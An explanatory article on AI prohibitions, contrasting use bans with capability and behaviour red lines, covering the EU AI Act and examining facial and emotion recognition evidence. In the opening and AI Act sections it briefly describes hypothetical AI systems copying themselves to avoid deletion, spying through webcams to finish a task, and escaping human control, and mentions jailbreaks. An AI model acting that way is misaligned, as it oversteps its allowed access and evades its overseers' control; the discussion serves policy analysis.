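# Bans on specific AI uses and red lines on dangerous AI capabilities

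## What the two kinds of prohibition are

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) allow an activity on conditions such as testing or disclosure, while a prohibition bans it outright. Governments and campaigners have proposed two broad kinds of prohibition for AI that work quite differently.

Suppose a city council forbids its police to use facial recognition. The software stays legal for its maker to sell and for shops to use, and an officer breaks the rule only by using it for police work. By contrast, a rule that no AI system may copy itself to another computer without human approval applies whatever the system's purpose. A system that copied itself to finish its user's accounts would break the rule, as would one that copied itself to avoid deletion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight fellow members of an expert council put a rule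 of this sort first in a list of possible limits in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, though they stressed that listing a rule did not mean recommending it as law.

The council's rule is a use ban, which forbids applying AI to a stated purpose or in a stated setting, whatever the system can do. The rule on copying is a behaviour red line, which means that a system must never act in the stated way, even if someone asks it to. A capability red line is stricter. It forbids anyone to build, keep or release a system that can do the dangerous thing, even if the system never does it.

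### Four things a rule can forbid

A prohibition can target a use, a behaviour, a capability or an outcome, meaning the resulting harm, however it came about. To restrict the tracking of people in public, for example, a legislator could target any of the four.

| Target | A rule against tracking people in public | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No police force may use AI to follow people through street cameras | Building and selling the software, and using it elsewhere |
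| Behaviour | No AI system may follow a person through cameras, even at its user's request | Owning a system that has the skill and never exercises it |
| Capability | Nobody may build, keep or release a system that can pick a stranger out of a camera feed | Tracking by human officers |
| Outcome | Nobody may compile a record of a stranger's movements without a court's permission | Any system, and any use of it, that produces no such record |

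Russell and his colleagues, who sort red lines into uses and behaviours only, also use surveillance as their example. EU law restricts how people may use AI video surveillance. Separately, they write, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own) must not spy through webcams, even if that would help it meet a legitimate request. So a behaviour rule covers cases where no person has done wrong, because the user wanted something harmless and the system took a harmful route to it.

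Behaviour red lines and capability red lines are easy to confuse, and campaigners do confuse them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives as an example of a behaviour red line that AI systems should be "unable to conduct public surveillance" by design. Read literally, that is a sweeping capability rule. A system that has the ability but dependably refuses to use it would satisfy a behaviour red line and breach a capability red line. How much this difference matters depends on how much one trusts refusals. The same essay points out that people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and anyone who expects that to continue has a reason to want the ability itself removed.

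Removing an ability also removes its beneficial uses, though. A system that can find a suspect in a crowd can also find an abducted child. A capability red line would prevent both searches, whereas a use ban can forbid one and permit the other. This is probably why hardly anyone proposes a capability red line for face matching, while many people propose one for designing biological weapons, where they think far less benefit would be lost.

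Outcome rules are the oldest of the four and need not mention AI. Laws on privacy, fraud and homicide already apply whatever tool the offender used. Their weakness is that they are enforced after someone has been harmed. People who argue for one of the other three targets are, in effect, arguing that waiting for the outcome is not good enough.

### Developers and deployers

A prohibition can apply to the developer, who builds an AI model or system, or to the deployer, which uses one under its own authority, such as a police force, employer or school. EU law calls the developer a "provider". A company becomes a provider when it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

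An organization can be both developer and deployer, as when a police force writes and uses its own face-matching software. More than two parties can also be involved. For example, one company trains a general-purpose model, another builds an exam-monitoring tool on top of it, and a university uses the tool on its students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a private person who uses facial recognition at home has no deployer's duties under EU law, but the maker of the system still has its own duties.

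Use bans apply most naturally to deployers, because they choose what a system is used for. Capability red lines apply to developers, because deployers such as schools and police forces seldom have any say in what a model learns. Neither pairing is logically necessary, and nearly every ban in the EU's law departs from the first.

### How the EU's AI Act holds both approaches

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The highest level covers practices that the law bans outright. The second covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or filtering job applications, which are legal if they meet certain requirements. The third covers uses that are subject only to transparency rules, and the fourth covers everything else. Most systems that are exempt from a ban fall into the high-risk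 level, so they still have to meet its requirements.

The bans are in Article 5. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law meant mainly to simplify the Act, added two more in July 2026, which apply from 2 December 2026. The list below condenses the amended article as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

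1. Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
2. Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same kind of harm.
3. Social scoring that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.
4. Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
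5. Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage.
6. Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
8. Real-time remote biometric identification (matching passers-by against a database as they are filmed) by police in public spaces, outside three listed purposes.
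9. Generating realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
10. Generating child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission counts nine bans, because it treats the last two as one. Breaking any of these rules can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sources disagree about when authorities could begin to act on breaches. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the Commission, in its first yearly review of the list, gives 2 August 2026 for the rules on enforcement.

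The Forum's analysts stress that Article 5 bans practices rather than technology, which is a fair description of the whole, but the individual bans are more mixed. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people depend partly on outcomes, since they apply only where significant harm follows or is likely to follow. Similarly, the ban on social scoring applies only where the score leads to unfair treatment. The ban on live biometric identification by police is the only one of the ten that covers use alone, so a company may still sell the equipment. The other nine apply to whoever markets the system as well as whoever runs it. The two newest bans come closest to a capability rule, since a developer can breach them by releasing a system that foreseeably produces the forbidden material and lacks adequate safeguards. However, the legislators added that developers remain free to build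 the technical ability to generate images.

Adding a ban to the list requires new legislation. The review just mentioned, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), sets two conditions for considering an addition. A new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU laws must leave a gap. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to write or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. This would have been a use ban aimed at a danger that people usually discuss in terms of capabilities. The Commission judged that existing EU laws seemed to cover the risk and put the idea on a list for monitoring.

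The Act covers dangerous capabilities in a separate part on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Some of these count as models "with systemic risk", and the preamble names much the same dangers for them as Russell's list. Recital 110 mentions models "making copies of themselves", help in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions.

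A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold differs from a red line because it measures the arithmetic used in training, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. The definition also differs because it is relative to the best models of the day, so the standard rises as the field advances, while a red line on self-copying would stay fixed.

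Under Article 55, this classification requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The article does not prohibit a model from having any particular ability, or specify a test result that would make release illegal. If a developer found that its model could copy itself across the internet, Article 55 would require it to deal with the risk, but the ability itself would not break any rule.

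The AI Act contains both approaches but gives them unequal force. The EU has decided in advance that no benefit justifies any of ten practices, apart from the exceptions it wrote down. For the capabilities that worry people most about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), it asks developers to be careful but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Supporters of capability red lines want governments to set that limit.

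### Two campaigns with one slogan

Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, have led the push for use bans. But EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) describes the two newest bans as rushed and complains that companies may still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. Reliability critics, who think the main danger of AI is that it fails while people trust it, often want the same uses banned for a different reason. The campaign for limits on capabilities and behaviour has relied more on AI scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who backed such limits at a Beijing meeting described in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

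Both sides call what they want "red lines". The Future of Privacy Forum applies the phrase to Article 5, and the Beijing scientists applied it to AI development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* draws on both traditions. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have backed it since its launch at the United Nations in September 2025. The shared phrase helps hold a coalition together, but it also lets a politician endorse red lines without saying whether that means a ban on cameras in the street or a limit on what a laboratory may build.

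### Definition, verification and enforcement

Any prohibition, whatever its target, has to pass three practical tests.

The first requirement is a definition clear enough for the people bound by the rule, and a court, to tell what would break it. Both of the opening examples are hard to apply even in simple cases. If a detective emails a photograph to a colleague in the next city, who runs it through facial recognition there, has the detective's force used the technology? If an AI agent makes a routine backup of the server it runs on, has it copied itself? *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then working through cases until little grey area remains between them.

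Bans on uses and red lines on capabilities differ in how compliance can be verified. A banned use leaves evidence such as contracts, cameras and case files, though the body holding that evidence may be the one that broke the rule. A capability that nobody has yet used leaves no such evidence, so inspectors have to test for it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would make developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross a line.

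Enforcing a prohibition requires someone with the power to act on a breach while acting can still do some good. World Economic Forum contributors expect governments to police uses mainly by penalising violations afterwards, as they do with most human conduct, and the behaviour of AI systems partly through design requirements before release. A city can discipline an officer who ran an unlawful search and order the force to delete the results. But if a system has already copied itself to computers that nobody can trace, fining its developer does not remove the copies.

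## The case for banning specific uses, with facial recognition as the example

A police face search converts a photograph into a set of measurements, compares it with a stored collection of other faces and returns the closest matches. People who want governments to ban these searches give two main reasons. The failure argument is that the software makes mistakes and officers act on them, so innocent people are jailed. The surveillance argument is that police should not be able to identify everyone who walks down a street, however accurate the software is. Campaigners often make both arguments at once, but the two justify different rules, and better software weakens the first while strengthening the second.

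### The failure argument

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They blame vendors and also critics, because in their view debates about AI ethics ask whether a system is fair or open to abuse without first asking whether it works. From a public database of more than 800 incidents, they picked 283 in which the technology itself had failed. Some of those systems attempted tasks that no system could do, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after deployment or never had the abilities their makers advertised. Michigan's fraud-detection software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims, and one claimant had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority continued a facial recognition pilot after a reported error rate of 100%.

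A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its costs, so it should not be on the market. This argument for a ban is attractive because a test can settle it, and nobody has to agree about the value of privacy first. But a ban based on it is provisional, because once the product works, people have to weigh its benefits against its costs. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, accepted this limit in 2019, when it asked governments and businesses to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate regulation was in place.

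Some critics of unreliable AI no longer object to facial recognition on the grounds that it fails. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the title phrase for AI that does not and cannot do what its sellers promise, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime. They exclude facial recognition because it has become accurate, and they think its greatest danger is what the wrong people could do with it when it works.

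### The surveillance argument

EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) begins by distinguishing verification from identification. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face does verification: at the owner's request, it compares one face with one stored template, and the data need never leave the phone. A street camera used for identification compares each face with a database that somebody else compiled, and the people in view may not know about it. Even if police are looking for one person, the system has to scan everyone. EDRi concludes that nobody can target remote identification at a single suspect, and that a person who needs to use the street cannot meaningfully refuse.

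The case for banning facial recognition does not depend on error rates. In 2021 the EU's own data protection authorities called for a general ban on its use in public places, saying the technology would mean "the end of anonymity in those places", according to ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces*. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch agreed that some uses are "inherently incompatible with fundamental rights", according to Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021). In AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, the group and its allies point to the persecution of Uyghurs in China and of protesters in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong. The main problem in those places was that the authorities were finding the people they wanted to find, not that they were misidentifying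 people.

The surveillance argument supports a much wider ban than the failure argument does. EDRi wants the ban to cover shops and councils as well as police, and recorded footage as well as live cameras, because investigators who search weeks of recordings can learn whom a journalist met or who visited a clinic. It also opposes any exceptions, comparing them to drilling a hole in a bucket. Amnesty International's *EU* goes further and comes close to a capability red line for face matching, since it would forbid the development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for identification.

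### How accurate the software is

Face-matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system reports a match. The system can fail to match someone who is in the database (a false negative) or match someone who isn't (a false positive). *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, explains that raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

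The same threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups. In NIST's examples, false positives were about 200 times as common among East Asian women as among European women in one case, and about 19 times as common among West African women in another. Elsewhere the gap was no more than threefold. NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, partly because its test database held far more East Asian women than European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. The ratios are better evidence that software products differ than that face matching is inherently biased.

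British police run around 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software, which is made by Cognitec. At the setting police used, searches returned the right person more than 99% of the time if that person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). But Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, at a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people was therefore more than a hundred times the rate for white people.

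The police knew about the bias and had a more accurate version available. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that forces successfully resisted that version because it gave them fewer potential suspects. This supports the failure argument, and better engineering does not answer it, because the people operating the system preferred the less accurate version.

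The Home Office has, however, bought better software from Idemia to replace its current system. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in official tests the new software found every person it should have and produced no false positives in any demographic group across a range of settings. Software performs better on test sets than on blurred doorbell footage, so it is unlikely to be perfect in use. But campaigners who say in 2026 that facial recognition cannot be made accurate, or must be biased, are relying on old evidence.

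### What an error rate means in a crowd

A facial recognition system with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are on the police's list. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are on the list, and the system correctly flags 90% of those 10, or nine people. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 99,990.

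| False alerts per face scanned | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 1 in 6,000 | about 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 1 in 250,000 | fewer than 1 | 9 | about 4% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the system in the top row as 99.9% accurate on innocent passers-by, but officers who stopped everyone it flagged would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The failure argument is strong at that error rate. It is weaker at one false alert per 6,000 faces, but still reasonable, because most of the people stopped would be innocent. It has almost no force at the rate in the bottom row, which is roughly what London's police now report.

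The surveillance argument does not weaken from row to row, because in each case the police scan 100,000 people to find nine. If anything, it gets stronger as accuracy improves, because an accurate system is more useful for following people for any reason, and police who trust their equipment buy more of it. Someone who opposes facial recognition only because it fails should be pleased by the bottom row, but someone who fears a state that can recognise everybody should find it the most alarming of the three.

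### How a match becomes a wrongful arrest

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June. The true number is probably higher because suspects do not always learn that a face search led police to them. Nobody knows how many searches police have run, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search can't be calculated.

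In some of these cases, the detectives seem to have done little more than run the search. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes how US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud in Kentucky, showed that he had not been at the bank.

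A ruling in Osorio's case may matter well beyond it. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio points out in his complaint that the police department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

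Elsewhere police did look for confirmation, but their method made things worse. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked his photograph from a line-up. In 2023 a robbery victim in the same city picked out Porcha Woodruff. Such a line-up is not independent evidence, because the software has already searched a huge collection for the person who most resembles the suspect. A witness who then picks that person may only be confirming the resemblance.

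Police sometimes made arrests even when the facts plainly contradicted the facial recognition match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the suspect in the footage was not. Robert Dillon told officers in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, and they treated the match as grounds to disbelieve him. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon and has campaigned for many local bans, argues that police let an "error-prone artificial intelligence system stand in for an investigation".

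All these arrests came from retrospective searches, in which police compare an image from a crime with stored photographs, and none came from live cameras. This is because an officer who responds to a live alert has the person in front of them and can check a name within minutes, whereas a detective with a retrospective match has only a photograph of a lookalike, and larger databases produce closer lookalikes. The arrests are therefore weak support for banning live cameras, as the EU has largely done for police. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) criticizes the AI Act for not banning retrospective identification at all, and the failure argument supports that criticism.

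A rule requiring officers to find other evidence before an arrest would, if followed, prevent most of these cases while giving up much less than a ban would. Supporters of a ban reply that such rules exist and officers ignore them. British police must also treat a retrospective match as intelligence, not evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results. The choice between a ban and better training depends on how long one is willing to wait for the training to work.

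### Local bans and why some of them loosened

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own agencies to use facial recognition. Somerville and Oakland followed the same year, and Boston in 2020. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban in 2020 to shops and other private businesses open to the public. San Francisco had to amend its rule within months because city agencies realised it outlawed the iPhones their staff carried. The amendment let agencies keep the phones but not use face unlock, which EDRi would count as harmless verification.

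Other places relaxed their bans further. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in 2022, amid a rise in violent crime, the city let police use it to investigate violent offences. Virginia barred local police forces from using it without the legislature's approval in 2021. The legislature gave that approval a year later, on condition that the software scored at least 98% for true positives in a NIST evaluation and performed similarly across demographic groups.

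Virginia's condition is what one would expect if the failure argument had carried the original ban. Legislators had been told that the software was inaccurate and biased, so they specified how accurate and unbiased it had to be. The same logic appears in a federal case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose staff had confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. A time limit makes sense if the objection is to careless use of a faulty tool, but not if it is to scanning shoppers at all.

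Bans built on the surveillance argument ought to last longer, but they need voters who care about being watched, and some do. According to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), the council of Bath, Maine, voted 8 to 1 in November 2026 to ban automated licence-plate readers, even though the city had not installed any and so had not seen one fail.

### The police reply

London's Metropolitan Police runs one of the largest live facial recognition programmes in any democracy. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including more than 100 sex offenders. The cameras scanned over three million faces in the last full year and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Trained officers review every alert, signs mark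 the cameras, and about 80% of Londoners approve of their use. A court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law. Rowley argues that campaigners are asking police to give up a proven tool for catching rapists.

This is a strong answer on false alerts. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. That compares well with many ordinary ways of choosing whom to stop. But the police cannot report how many wanted people walked past undetected, because nobody counts them.

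Eight of those ten people were Black. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half the people scanned were Black, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance about one time in 18. If the crowd had resembled London as a whole, where about one resident in seven is Black, the chance would be a few in a million. The force's defence therefore depends partly on its own choices, because the police decided where to put the cameras and whom to put on the list.

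The value of the arrests is harder to judge than their number. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces in 2025, or one for every 3,500 people scanned. A six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon had a slightly higher rate, with 173 arrests from over 470,000 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Police on the railways spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). We can't tell from these figures how many of the people arrested would have been caught anyway. Of the 962 arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial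 recognition use even amid legal challenge*, and police might have found some of them by visiting their homes.

In response to that year's results, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) cited the same figure of three million faces as the police, but described it as the number of people subjected to mass surveillance. The two sides disagree about whether the check itself is a harm. To Rowley, a person who is checked against a list and not matched has lost nothing. EDRi would reply that this person had no say in the check and cannot know who is on the list, or who will be on it next year. The last point seems to me the strongest, because a government can change the list without changing the cameras. Hungary changed its law in 2025 so that police could use facial recognition on people attending banned Pride marches, and AlgorithmWatch petitioned the European Commission to intervene.

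Good results are leading to more cameras, as expected under the surveillance argument. The Metropolitan Police planned permanent live cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November the force began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and search a million custody images.

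The British government has chosen to regulate police facial recognition instead of banning it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. A watchdog with real powers could do a lot about biased software and careless detectives, but it would do nothing for people who object to the scanning itself. EDRi warned in January 2023, a month after EU ministers agreed to weaken the proposed ban, that such a law could become the first step towards a legal basis for the practice it was meant to restrain.

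## Emotion recognition and bans on AI that lacks a scientific basis

Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily data, and often nobody can check whether it is right. Engineers can count a face-matching system's mistakes and work to reduce them, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Critics of emotion recognition say it cannot do what its sellers promise and better engineering will not help. The EU partly agreed, and has banned the software in workplaces and schools since February 2025.

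### From a scowl to a judgement

A call centre might run emotion recognition on its staff's webcams. When an agent lowers her brows and tightens her lips, the software detects the movement, labels it anger and adds it to a weekly report. Her manager might then conclude from the report that she is bad with customers.

The software may well be right about her brows, but the label is wrong if she was only concentrating or had a headache. Even a perfect emotion detector would not justify the manager's conclusion, because she may have been angry but still polite to a caller who was insulting her.

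Confusing concentration with anger is a common error. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) used 36 videos of people doing craft work with a robot's help. Human observers mostly described the people as focused or content, while an older kind of face-reading software gave more negative descriptions.

### How well faces track feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential review of the science. Its five authors came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. It covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published it. It focuses on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and examines whether each has a facial expression that identifies it.

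People can use a facial expression to diagnose an emotion only if it is reliable and specific. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if people usually scowl when they are angry, and a specific one if they seldom scowl when they aren't. Both conditions must hold across different people, situations and cultures.

Reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues relied on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people showed the expected expression in about 19% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of an expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't scowl.

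Less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. That rate greatly affects how reliable the software is. Suppose the call-centre agent is angry for 5% of her shift, scowls in 20% of her angry moments and scowls in 5% of her other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, she is angry in 50 and scowls in 10 of them, but she also scowls in about 48 of the 950 moments when she isn't angry. Software that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about roughly five out of six scowls, and would miss 40 of the 50 angry moments. The 5% rate of scowling when she isn't angry is invented for this example, but an employer who buys the software probably has no better figure.

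Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches, only eight gave the smile that psychologists long took as a sign of real happiness, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes. All eight were interacting with other people at the time.

The cross-cultural evidence is mostly about how people interpret faces, not how they move them. The review found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions in a small, remote society during emotional events. Researchers had instead shown people photographs. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania could usually tell a pleasant expression from an unpleasant one, but of 27 who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched the wide-eyed, gasping face to a story about fear. Trobriand Islanders in the South Pacific interpret the same face as a threat. Older experiments found much more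 agreement, partly because they gave people a short list of emotion words to choose from. People who can answer freely often give a word that doesn't name an emotion, such as "looking".

Many emotion researchers take a more positive view of the evidence. In a 2014 survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 119 of 149 respondents saw compelling evidence for universal signals of some emotions in the face or voice. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan, identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, other psychologists noted in a commentary published with the review that most scientists consider expressions meaningful even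 without a one-to-one match to six emotions.

These positions are closer than they look, because Barrett and colleagues also think faces carry information. A weak correlation could be useful to a film studio that averages the reactions of 10,000 viewers, since the errors partly cancel out, but it is of little use to a manager deciding about one employee.

### The airport programme

The United States tried reading people's behaviour on a large scale before AI was involved. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) posted officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the results in *Aviation Security* (2013).

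The TSA had spent about $900 million on screening passengers by their behaviour when GAO audited the programme. The auditors examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. The government had run its own validation study, but the officers in it knew which passengers had been picked at random and which for their behaviour. Of 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs they looked for were subjective.

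GAO recommended that the TSA limit the programme's funding until it had valid evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, disagreed. The TSA later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support them, but 175 of those contained no valid evidence for any particular sign. The TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017.

These were human observers, and software might notice things that people miss. But it would have to learn from examples in which someone knew whether the person was being deceptive. It won't learn much from labels supplied by people who cannot detect deception, and airports catch too few terrorists to provide better labels.

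### What tests of current AI models measure

AI models have become good at reading expressions the way people read them. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that take both images and text on 2,500 computer-generated faces that four psychology experts had rated. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, their agreement with one another was 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models averaged 0.55 against individual experts, and all eleven agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. An earlier evaluation on the same faces had concluded that such models were barely better than guessing, largely because of how the questions were asked.

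Other results are more mixed. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, found that Google's Gemini 2 Pro matched people at naming the emotion in acted voices (47% against 45%) but scored lower on negative gestures (59% against 77%). In a pilot test for *EmoS* (2026), the newer Gemini-3 scored below 70% when sorting clips into seven basic categories. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that language models averaged 81% on standard emotional intelligence tests, where people average 56%.

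None of these scores measures whether a model correctly identifies what someone feels. Hallmen and colleagues say that their ratings record how observers perceive an expression. Piterman and colleagues used performances, so the right answer was the emotion the actor was told to portray. The emotional intelligence tests measure agreement with an answer key. Barrett and colleagues had already criticized researchers for calling this kind of agreement "accuracy".

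In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained speech and language models on observers' labels of speakers' emotions, then compared the models' predictions with what the speakers said they felt. They scored agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On one set of recordings, a speech model scored 0.48 at predicting how excited observers thought a speaker was, but only 0.03 at predicting how excited speakers said they were. Predictions of whether speakers felt good or bad mostly scored around 0.3, but the best model scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when people were talking about something that seemed to matter a great deal to them.

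These models were fairly small, and a larger one might do better. But in the same recordings, the observers' ratings of excitement didn't agree at all with the speakers' own ratings, so even a model that copied the observers perfectly would be wrong about how excited the speakers said they were.

Self-reports are not a perfect standard either, since people can misjudge or fail to notice their own feelings. Barrett and colleagues point out that every available measure of emotion depends partly on human judgement. It is therefore harder to determine whether emotion recognition works than whether face matching does, and harder for a vendor to prove that its product works.

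### What the EU banned

Recital 44 of the AI Act, which gives the reasons for the ban, lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as the technology's main shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests in their review, which the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite.

EU legislators limited the ban on emotion recognition to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. A shopper who dislikes a camera can go elsewhere, but an employee or pupil usually can't. The technology's poor scientific basis alone would justify a ban everywhere, but it is legal in other settings, where it counts as high-risk. In the Commission's examples, whether a use is banned depends largely on who is being watched and for what purpose.

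| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking the staff's anger by voice | Tracking the customers' anger by voice |
| Supermarket | Tracking whether the staff look happy | Judging whether a customer is about to commit a robbery, with safeguards for staff |
| Online exam | Inferring that a student is anxious | Following a student's eyes to catch cheating |
| Language-learning app | A school requires students to use its emotion recognition | A person uses the same app privately |

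The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and an employer may not screen staff for burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress or boredom in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if lapses would put someone in danger, but may not use the data to assess their performance. The ban does not cover software that detects a tired driver, because the law treats fatigue as a physical state.

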